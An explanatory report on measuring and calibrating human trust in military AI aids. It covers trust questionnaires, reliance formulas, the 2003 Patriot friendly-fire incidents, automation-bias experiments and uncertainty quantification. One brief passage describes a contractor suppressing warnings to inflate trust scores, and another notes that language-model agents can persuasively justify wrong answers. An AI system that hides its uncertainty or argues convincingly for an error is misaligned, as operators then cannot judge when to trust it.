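General statements may also be too vague for a particular job. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) presents a questionnaire that testers can adapt to one machine and one task. It measures "responsivity", or how well an AI system supports people's work in that setting. In a pilot, scores were higher and less scattered for the version meant to be more responsive, and the specific wording made the answers easier to interpret. The pilot also produced evidence that participants had copied and pasted responses,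 and such inattention makes a questionnaire less reliable.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Researchers often use factor analysis to find out what a questionnaire measures. Suppose a teacher has 100 pupils' marks in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish. Pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and those who do well in French tend to do well in Spanish, but algebra marks are a poorer guide to French marks. Factor analysis uses the correlations between the marks to find groups of subjects like these, and treats each group as the effect of something hidden, called a factor. Here it would find two factors but would not name them. The teacher has to infer from the subjects in each group that the factors are probably ability in mathematics and ability in languages.

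In a trust questionnaire, the statements take the place of the school subjects. If all the answers reflect one attitude, they should rise and fall together. Jian and colleagues expected this because they had found a correlation of about −0.95 between how closely words were related to trust and how closely they were related to distrust (−1 would mean perfect opposites). They concluded that a single score was enough. Users of the scale therefore often reverse the answers to the five negative statements and combine all 12.

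That correlation, however, was about the meanings of words. It shows that people who know English regard "honesty" as a sign of trust and "deception" as a sign of distrust, not that a soldier who grows less suspicious of a particular machine will grow equally confident in it.

Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, using 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army experiments in which people worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets. Answers to "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable" correlated at 0.90, so the two statements were almost interchangeable. Being confident in the system and *not* being wary of it correlated at only 0.27. The analysis produced two related factors, one for the five distrust statements and one for the seven trust statements. "I am familiar with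 the system" fitted poorly, which is unsurprising, since people can be familiar with a system they know is bad. Many participants had completed the questionnaire repeatedly, so the researchers repeated the analysis with one questionnaire from each of 91 people and found the same two factors.

Scharowski and colleagues reached a similar result with 1,485 Americans, who watched videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot. In one video the car drove safely through a city, and in another it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.1 out of 7 for the safe car and 2.1 for the dangerous one, and average distrust was 2.9 and 5.0 respectively, so the scores at least separated a good system from an obviously bad one. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, but still not closely. One standard measure of error fell from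 0.157 to 0.103, and the researchers wanted it below 0.06.

Some of the separation between trust and distrust may come from how the statements are worded and ordered, because all five distrust statements are negative and appear together at the start. Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the full explanation. People's trust scores rose moderately with their positive emotions, but their distrust scores were only weakly linked to those emotions. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two links should have been equally strong.

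At the air base, combining the answers about trust and distrust into one score could hide a useful difference between defenders. A defender with low trust and low distrust may not know the aid yet and could benefit from practice. A defender with high distrust may suspect that the aid will cause a friendly-fire accident, and practice will not help much unless somebody deals with that suspicion.

The scale has other weaknesses. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that its original form is skewed towards positive ratings. Researchers also often reword it for their own systems, and the *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undo a scale's validation. A score of 5 out of 7 therefore means little by itself. It is safer to compare scores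 from people who rated two versions of a system on the same statements.

### Asking soldiers about armed robots

Mezzacappa and colleagues, at the US Army's Armaments Center, thought the published scales would miss what matters about trusting a weapon in battle. They gathered data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events ranging from a table-top exercise to live fire.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
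|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks with no robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Live drop demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems in use, handled the equipment and heard why it sometimes failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks; 11 of them trained with and used an armed drone |
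| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained to shoot with an armed four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

The researchers wrote their questionnaire with help from experts at the West Point military academy. In it, soldiers chose between an AI system and a "battle buddy", the comrade who looks after them in combat, for tasks in which a mistake could kill. These included providing covering fire, protecting a flank, staying hidden and avoiding friendly fire. Soldiers gave ratings from 1 to 5, answered true-or-false questions and briefly explained their choices.

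Factor analysis of the answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event produced four factors. One concerned whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it consisted of positive questions about trust yet counted against trust in the model. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and blamed some confusing questions and some that asked two things at once. The sample may also have been too small. The three events involved 67 soldiers, whereas Scharowski and colleagues sought at least 700 responses for each video.

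The live-fire event was meant to test how trust changes with performance. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups and planned for each group's drones to succeed to a different degree. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its weapon and completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones "an important data point" on trust. It was relevant experience for the soldiers, but it must have made the planned comparison harder, since every group could see that the drones were fragile.

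The study's strength is its realism. Researchers spent a month with soldiers, from before their training until after the mock battles. They fitted commanders and operators with audio recorders, attached cameras to the operators' uniforms, and used errors from the exercises to design the virtual environment. When they published in 2025, they were still analysing the recordings, and they reported no trust scores and no comparison of trust with reliance. So far the project has shown how to collect such evidence from soldiers and how hard it is to write questions for them, but not how much soldiers trust armed robots.

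### Do trust scores predict what people do?

Porter and Fealing tested TOAST against behaviour, using 294 people recruited online, not soldiers. Participants had to send boxes of live bullets to troops and boxes of empty casings to a warehouse. An automated assistant called Helper announced where it would send each closed box. Participants could accept that, or press a key, wait a second, look inside and decide for themselves. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. Participants completed TOAST before training, after a round of up to 60 single decisions, and after a second round in which they had to hand four boxes at a time to Helper or keep them, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a mistake.

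After the single decisions, TOAST scores fell among people with the poor Helper and did not change significantly among people with the good one, which is how a measure of trust should respond. But in the round with penalties, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, although Helper's accuracy had not changed. Perhaps people disliked being unable to change their minds after each box, or noticed Helper's mistakes more when those mistakes lost them more points.

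The proportion of participants who chose to do the work themselves rose with the penalty, from 56% at the lowest penalty to as much as 69%. Porter and Fealing found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how strongly each person's choices responded to the penalty and that person's final TOAST score.

This result is weaker evidence against TOAST than it may appear. Someone who used Helper for every box and someone who never used it would both show no response to the penalty, so the comparison is little evidence of whether TOAST scores predict overall reliance. The stakes were also low, at a few points and a 50-cent bonus. Still, Porter and Fealing recommend widespread use of TOAST to predict how people will accept new systems, and their experiment does not support that.

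They also found that participants took about 15 decisions on average to settle into a steady pattern of reliance, and that 12% never did. If defenders tried the air-base aid on only five aircraft, testers might record little more than their first impressions.

### Counting the right acceptances

Helper's boxes were closed, so participants could decide how often to rely on it but could not tell which boxes it had got wrong. At an air base, the most important skill is recognizing which labels are wrong.

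Suppose radio jamming reduces the aid's accuracy to 80 correct labels out of 100. Three defenders, Adams, Baker and Clark, see the same 100 labels. A defender who rejects a label treats the aircraft as the opposite of what the label says. Adams accepts every label. Baker has heard that the aid is 80% accurate and accepts 80 labels at random. Clark also accepts 80, but checks the radar picture and accepts 76 right labels and only 4 wrong ones.

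Baker can expect to accept 64 of the 80 right labels (80%) and reject 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 68 correct decisions. Clark can expect to accept 76 right labels and reject 16 wrong ones, for a total of 92.

| Defender | Labels accepted | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 100 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Baker (expected) | 80 | 68 | 80% | 20% |
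| Clark | 80 | 92 | 20% | 5% |

The last two columns come from simple formulas:

- *Over-reliance* = wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels
- *Under-reliance* = right labels rejected ÷ all right labels

If *R* is the number of right labels, *W* the number of wrong ones, *O* over-reliance and *U* under-reliance, then:

correct decisions = *R*(1 − *U*) + *W*(1 − *O*)

For Clark, that is 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.80 = 92.

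Average trust cannot show whether a person trusts the right labels. Baker and Clark both accept 80% of the labels from an aid that is 80% accurate, but Clark makes 24 more correct decisions than Baker. A tester who looked only at averages would call both of them perfectly calibrated. They might also give identical answers to a questionnaire, since both could honestly say they are fairly confident in the aid.

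Baker does worse than Adams, who doesn't think about the labels at all. If an aid is right with probability *p* and a person accepts a proportion *a* of its labels at random, the expected proportion of correct decisions is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). When *p* is more than one half, this proportion rises with *a*, so someone who cannot tell good labels from bad ones will make the most correct decisions on average by accepting them all, not by matching the acceptance rate to the aid's accuracy.

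That advice works only if all mistakes are equally bad, but killing a friendly crew and letting a bomber through do different amounts of harm. Testers should therefore calculate the rates separately for "friendly" and "hostile" labels. In the aid's original 1,000 test flights, 45 of the 50 wrong labels were friendly aircraft labelled "hostile", and the other five were hostile aircraft labelled "friendly". A defender who caught the 45 and accepted the other five would have an over-reliance of only 10%, but would have missed all five of the mislabelled hostile aircraft.

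The formulas also need many wrong labels. An aid that is 95% accurate mislabels about one aircraft in 20, so a defender would have to see around 400 aircraft to meet 20 mistakes. Testers can save time by adding mistakes deliberately, but if they add many, the defenders may notice that the aid has become less reliable and check it more than they would in service.

### When a score becomes a target

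Testers may also want to score a system before anyone uses it. For this purpose, Pomales and Charnetzki proposed their trustworthiness checklists to Pentagon testers in September 2025. One checklist has 14 items on the requirements that developers write for an AI system. The items include whether the requirements provide for records of the model's performance, identify possible biases, set limits for the hardware and let users report problems. The lead tester completes the checklist with the programme manager and other experts.

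The checklist is sensible as a guide to planning tests, because a "no" shows testers where to look. For example, if the developers haven't set limits for the hardware, testers should push it until it fails.

The briefing also calls the result a quantitative metric, but doesn't explain how to combine the answers into a number. With a simple total, a system that lacked only a privacy measure would score 13 out of 14, the same as a system that lacked only a plan for what happens outside the model's safe operating limits. Most items also concern what the developers have specified, and a written procedure may not work. Pomales and Charnetzki were still seeking partners for pilot projects to validate their recommendations.

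The danger would grow if a contractor's payment depended on the score. A measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, a principle named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A contractor could raise the checklist score by writing 14 short documents, without improving the aid. Trust questionnaires such as TOAST have the same weakness. A contractor who needed higher TOAST scores could make the aid more accurate, but could also remove the confidence percentages that worry defenders, or suppress warnings so that the aid surprised them less often. If a commander ordered defenders to accept 80% of labels because the aid was 80% accurate, Baker would meet that target exactly.

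Razin and Alexander give Tesla as a commercial example of trust that exceeded performance. In early 2022 it was the company people trusted most to develop safe self-driving cars, yet its cars accounted for 91% of crashes involving self-driving technology. They think Tesla concentrated on winning trust instead of matching it to what the cars could do. The crash figure is weak evidence for this because it depends partly on how many Teslas were on the road, though Razin and Alexander believe the cars' popularity explains only part of it.

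Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance are harder to manipulate if testers report them together. A contractor who persuades defenders to accept more labels of every kind will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. To improve both, defenders have to get better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The contractor could still train them on the test cases, so somebody else should choose those cases and keep them secret.

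### Criticism of trust calibration in 2026

Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that tries to measure calibration while people use it. It scores a person's trust, mainly from whether they accept its answers and partly from their ratings. It also scores the system's trustworthiness, using performance evidence that an observer enters, and subtracts that score from the trust score. A large positive gap counts as over-trust and a large negative gap as under-trust. Either one triggers a warning and an attempt to correct the problem.

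The researchers tested it on hiring, financial and legal tasks, in 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps. The trustworthiness score started from the AI model's general test results, which might have little to do with the task. Lowering the thresholds for riskier tasks did not make the system's responses match the risk. The researchers traced both faults to comparing two single numbers, and concluded that a calibration system should work from the underlying evidence. The trial was small, and the trustworthiness score depended on an observer's opinion instead of a count of mistakes. But Baker and Clark illustrate the same problem, because trust minus trustworthiness would be about zero for both of them.

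In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined decisions, but object to applying it where the goals, options or possible outcomes are unclear. Researchers typically vary how trustworthy an AI system is and measure whether people's reliance on it changes to match. Benk and Sokol argue that this method assumes somebody knows the right answers, the standard for judging the system stays the same, and the choices are fixed in advance.

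They imagine a hiker at a fork in a path, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. Under a calibration test, this would count as appropriate reliance, because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and the test does not cover those options.

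The objection about right answers is fairly weak for the air-base aid, because testers usually know whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. It is stronger for software that recommends which target to attack first, since it may be impossible to know, even afterwards, what would have happened if the commander had chosen another target.

The objection about fixed choices applies to both. The formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance assume that a defender must accept a label or choose its opposite. A real defender may be able to call the pilot on another radio channel, ask a neighbouring radar station, or send people to the shelters and wait a few more seconds. Testers could add such options to a trial and record whether defenders use them at sensible times, but they would have to decide what counts as sensible. Benk and Sokol propose judging how people frame a decision and choose a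 strategy, as well as the result. They admit this is difficult, because few people would call the hiker's decision a success after a head injury, however well the hiker had reasoned.

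## When do military operators trust a system too much or too little?

The best-documented case of soldiers trusting an automated weapon too much is the US Army's use of the Patriot air-defence missile in 2003. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft with it after its computer reported incoming missiles that did not exist. *Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine would do better.

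### Patriot before 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's problems to its origins. Engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot mattered little compared with a missed warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many kinds of aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules handled ambiguous cases poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

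The Army changed its mind because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army reported success against most of the Scuds it engaged, although critics disputed this. Razin and Alexander note that 28 American soldiers died in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, when Patriot failed to engage a Scud, and that close calls with friendly aircraft were reported repeatedly. The Army was still confident after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

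Patriot's tests before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included only a few attempts to intercept aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Many friendly aircraft in the war had features that none of those tests included. Patriot also had a known fault. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misidentifying one type of flying object as another. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the Army did not cover it in operators' training.

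### How crews shot down two friendly aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent a query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

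The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the airmen. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, and the descending Tornado met them. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

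Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited. The inquiry gives them about one minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives them less than 10 seconds. They might have had time to radio a neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but little more than time to read the screen if they had 10 seconds. The longer figure seems better supported, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, and Hawley does not explain the shorter one. Razin and Alexander also believe that the operators in both incidents had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagement.

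After the Tornado incident, commanders apparently wanted a further check before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. By Hawley's 2017 account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten under pressure.

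Patriot also destroyed or probably destroyed all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile. If Patriot misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The air-base aid's "hostile" labels are unreliable for the same reason.

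### Why the crews trusted it

The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the British inquiry. The Defense Science Board also found that operators learned to trust the software, which it thought suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let officers' skill at tracking aircraft "atrophy".

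Hawley puts much of the blame on drills. Crews practised set routines until they could pass an evaluation, and passing convinced them and their commanders that they were ready for combat. The drills did not teach them to ask whether a track made sense. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley predicted the trouble in 1992, so he has a personal stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board support its main point.

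There had been signs that the tracks could be wrong. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described operators seeing false missile tracks, some caused by nothing and some by American aircraft, and wondering which tracks were real (The Register, 2004). Iraq's air force was also grounded, and the physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that there was therefore no reason to fire at any aircraft, but this was little help to crews who believed they were firing at missiles.

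Blaming this on careless individual soldiers would be unfair. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew that hit the Tornado had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. An Army board did recommend a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, saying there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, but Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. Over-trust was also only one of several causes, since a working transponder would have saved the Tornado whatever the crew believed about Patriot.

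### Too little trust

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents this as a case of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

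The US Navy's investigation suggests that the Vincennes crew misread the ship's data rather than distrusted it. The recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending. The case is therefore better evidence of how stress can distort people's reading of correct data than of aversion to machines. In the Patriot cases, by contrast, the crews acted on wrong information from the computer.

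Fighter pilots are a clearer example of wariness that changed with experience. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic system to prevent collisions with the ground. If the system calculates that the aircraft is about to crash, perhaps because the pilot has passed out in a hard turn, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Pilots had reason to worry, because an unnecessary pull-up at low altitude or in combat could be dangerous. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for a study published in 2017 and found that they generally trusted the system but kept some healthy scepticism. The system's reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, helped build that trust.

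These were interviews, so they can't show whether the pilots trusted the system as much as it deserved. The pilots also had clearer feedback than Patriot crews get. When the system saves an unconscious pilot, everyone in the squadron can learn that it was right. A Patriot crew may not find out for hours what it has hit, and if it holds its fire, it may never know whether the computer's warning was correct.

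Too little trust can also be fatal in air defence. Hawley warns that operators facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles could be overwhelmed if they insisted on checking each one. Patriot has an automatic mode because of this danger.

### Experiments on who follows the machine

Accidents show that over-trust happens but not how common it is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested for it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

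In most rounds, once participants had answered, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the recommendation was right or wrong

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, how often they did so depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and use. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts that people with the least background would change their answers 20% of the time, those with somewhat more 25% and those with the most 16%. The researchers interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about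 it.

The result is suggestive, but these percentages do not measure automation bias directly, because they count every change of answer, including sensible changes in response to good advice. A person who changed 16% of their answers might have had excellent judgement or been too stubborn to accept correction. The low figure for people with the most AI background is also less certain, because only 25 participants answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

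Horowitz and Kahn also looked at participants who had done poorly in practice, focusing on changes that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people tell good advice from bad, as well as affecting how much advice they take.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for junior military personnel on a task like this. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's answer against the picture.

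| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The AI was wrong in only about half of these trials, so the rates for each piece of wrong advice are roughly twice as high. After adjusting for differences such as sex, practice scores and background in AI, the researchers estimated these rates at 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

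Cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the young people from the public hardly distinguished between the two. That is a good sign, because evidence of testing should affect trust.

The researchers conclude that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, but the table's last row is doubtful evidence for this. Its 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519), not only those in which the AI disagreed with the cadet. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was right from the start, the AI agreed and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also accept that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they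 distrust the AI.

The researchers say they can't definitively prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were all at an American academy in 2025, while the public came from nine countries in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. More of the cadets had also studied science or engineering. The researchers adjusted for only some of these differences.

It is also hard to generalize from either group to a Patriot crew. Participants faced no danger and had no commander telling them to trust the adviser. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas real crews may use a system for months without seeing it fail. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving the air-base aid might therefore make its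 remaining mistakes harder for defenders to catch. Because participants always answered before hearing any advice, the experiments could not test whether people overlook a danger when a machine gives no warning.

### Pressure, boredom and training

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when an AI advised them. The harder rounds came last and could combine less time with more hidden features, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. The result is consistent with people relying on advice when they are less able to judge for themselves, which may be reasonable if the adviser is good.

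Air-defence crews also go through long periods in which nothing happens. In an email after the 2003 incidents, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could be vigilant after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation contributes to both. It gives operators less to do but more indicators to watch. Because they no longer control the system directly, they notice problems later and take longer to understand them. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long in these conditions, which suggests that telling a crew to pay more attention will achieve little.

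Training can reduce over-trust, but it can also cause it, as it did with Patriot crews. After 2003 the Army began including incidents like the two shootings in its courses, and taught crews how to query the system to check its labels. Changing what crews did was harder. In 2005 and 2006 Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a test of new Patriot software. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but its soldiers still performed below the required level. During the test they made friendly-fire mistakes similar to those of 2003. In 2017 Hawley reported that such mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

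Hawley would instead let crews build trust gradually as they work through difficult cases, so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it. Crews would also need to stay in their jobs long enough to become experts, but the Army usually moves people between posts too soon for that. Simulators can help, although it is hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to step in. For the defenders at the air base, a suitable exercise would include damaged friendly aircraft with silent transponders and show the defenders afterwards which labels were wrong.

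### The US Air Force's debate in 2026

The US Air Force now wants its people to work with uncrewed combat aircraft and with AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. Getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026). Airmen hear contradictory advice about AI. In May, Vice President JD Vance warned graduating cadets not to "submit" to it (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

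Kendall also thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The Patriot experience supports this only if the exercises include the aircraft's failures. Exercises in which everything works would raise trust whether or not the aircraft are reliable. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND that proposes a series of certificates through which airmen would add to their AI skills over time. The West Point results give some reason to hope this would help, but certificates could also become another measure of training completed instead of skill.

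At a conference in September, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, argued that airmen need to trust their systems when drones arrive in large numbers and leave only seconds to react. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt wants people to begin in the loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt has a point about speed, and the Army accepted the same argument for using Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds. Problems arose when crews kept relying on that mode around many friendly aircraft. Hiatt's employer would also benefit if airmen trusted such systems more.

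None of these statements shows how much airmen trust AI agents, or whether they catch the agents' mistakes. The experiments with cadets and the public may not be much of a guide either. The AI adviser in those experiments only called an aircraft friendly or hostile, whereas an agent built on a language model can also write a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer.

### Does a person in the decision make it safer?

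Officials often offer human approval as a safeguard, but its value depends on which of the machine's recommendations the person rejects. Suppose a defender must approve each "hostile" label from the air-base aid before anyone fires. In testing, 45 of the aid's 140 "hostile" labels were wrong, and it missed five hostile aircraft.

| What the defender does | Friendly aircraft fired at | Hostile aircraft let through |
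|---|---|---|
| Approves every label | 45 | 5 |
| Rejects one label in five at random | 36 | 24 |
| Rejects 36 of the wrong labels and 10 of the right ones | 9 | 15 |

A defender who approves everything only adds delay. One who rejects labels at random spares nine friendly aircraft but lets 19 more hostile ones through. Even the skilled defender in the last row lets through ten more hostile aircraft than the aid would alone. Protecting 36 friendly crews may well be worth that, but it would not be if each hostile aircraft could destroy a crowded barracks.

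To match the skilled defender, a person usually needs information the machine has not used. The crew that shot at the Tornado had very little of this. They lacked the codes for the second identification signal and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. US policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the controls.

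Adding a human step can also create new ways to fail. Commanders put the launchers on standby to give people a second look, and the officer's misunderstanding of the arrangement led to the loss of the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board still recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training, and repairs to the faulty identification system. This combination is more convincing than an added approval step alone.

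More human control also carries risks. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile would often have arrived before the crew received permission. Patriot crews had no more ballistic missiles to engage in that campaign, so the rule was never tested.

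## How is a system's uncertainty calculated, and does showing it help people?

A defender who must approve the air-base aid's "hostile" labels needs some evidence of which ones are wrong to do better than rejecting them at random. That evidence might come from a second sensor, or from the confidence percentage beside each label if it tends to be lower when the label is wrong. Engineers have several methods for calculating such figures, known together as uncertainty quantification. But a mathematically sound figure doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions, and experiments testing whether it helps have had mixed results.

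### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. If friendly transports and hostile bombers sometimes approach at the same speed and height and on the same route, the aid can't tell them apart by those measurements, however many flights it was trained on. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what a model hasn't learned. For example, if an aid was trained on only three night flights, its classifications of aircraft at night will be uncertain.

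The division is useful because it suggests how to reduce the uncertainty. More flights should reduce epistemic uncertainty, while reducing noise may require a new sensor. But the line between the two depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to most people but would be fairly predictable to someone who knew the coin's exact physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce noise that people call irreducible. A camera, for instance, might distinguish the bombers from the transports.

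*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more data would remove, but it is measured by how much someone would learn about the answer by discovering the hidden fact behind it. Young's counterexample can be adapted to the air base. Suppose that all aircraft on a new northern route belong to one side, which is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that the aid was trained only on southern flights, which give no clue about the north. Identifying a single northern aircraft would reveal which side they all belong to, so the measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic. The definition counts none of it, because another million southern flights would leave the odds at 50:50.

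Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only a different source of data would remove. Recording more ordinary flights in response to every uncertain label could cost a programme a lot of money without providing any information about the north.

### From a score to a probability

A typical classifier first produces a raw score for each possible label. It then converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

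percentage for a label = *e*^(its score) ÷ the sum of *e*^(score) over all labels

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. If the aid gives an aircraft a score of 3 for "hostile" and 0 for "friendly", the "hostile" percentage is *e*³ ÷ (*e*³ + *e*⁰), which is 20.1 ÷ 21.1, or about 95%.

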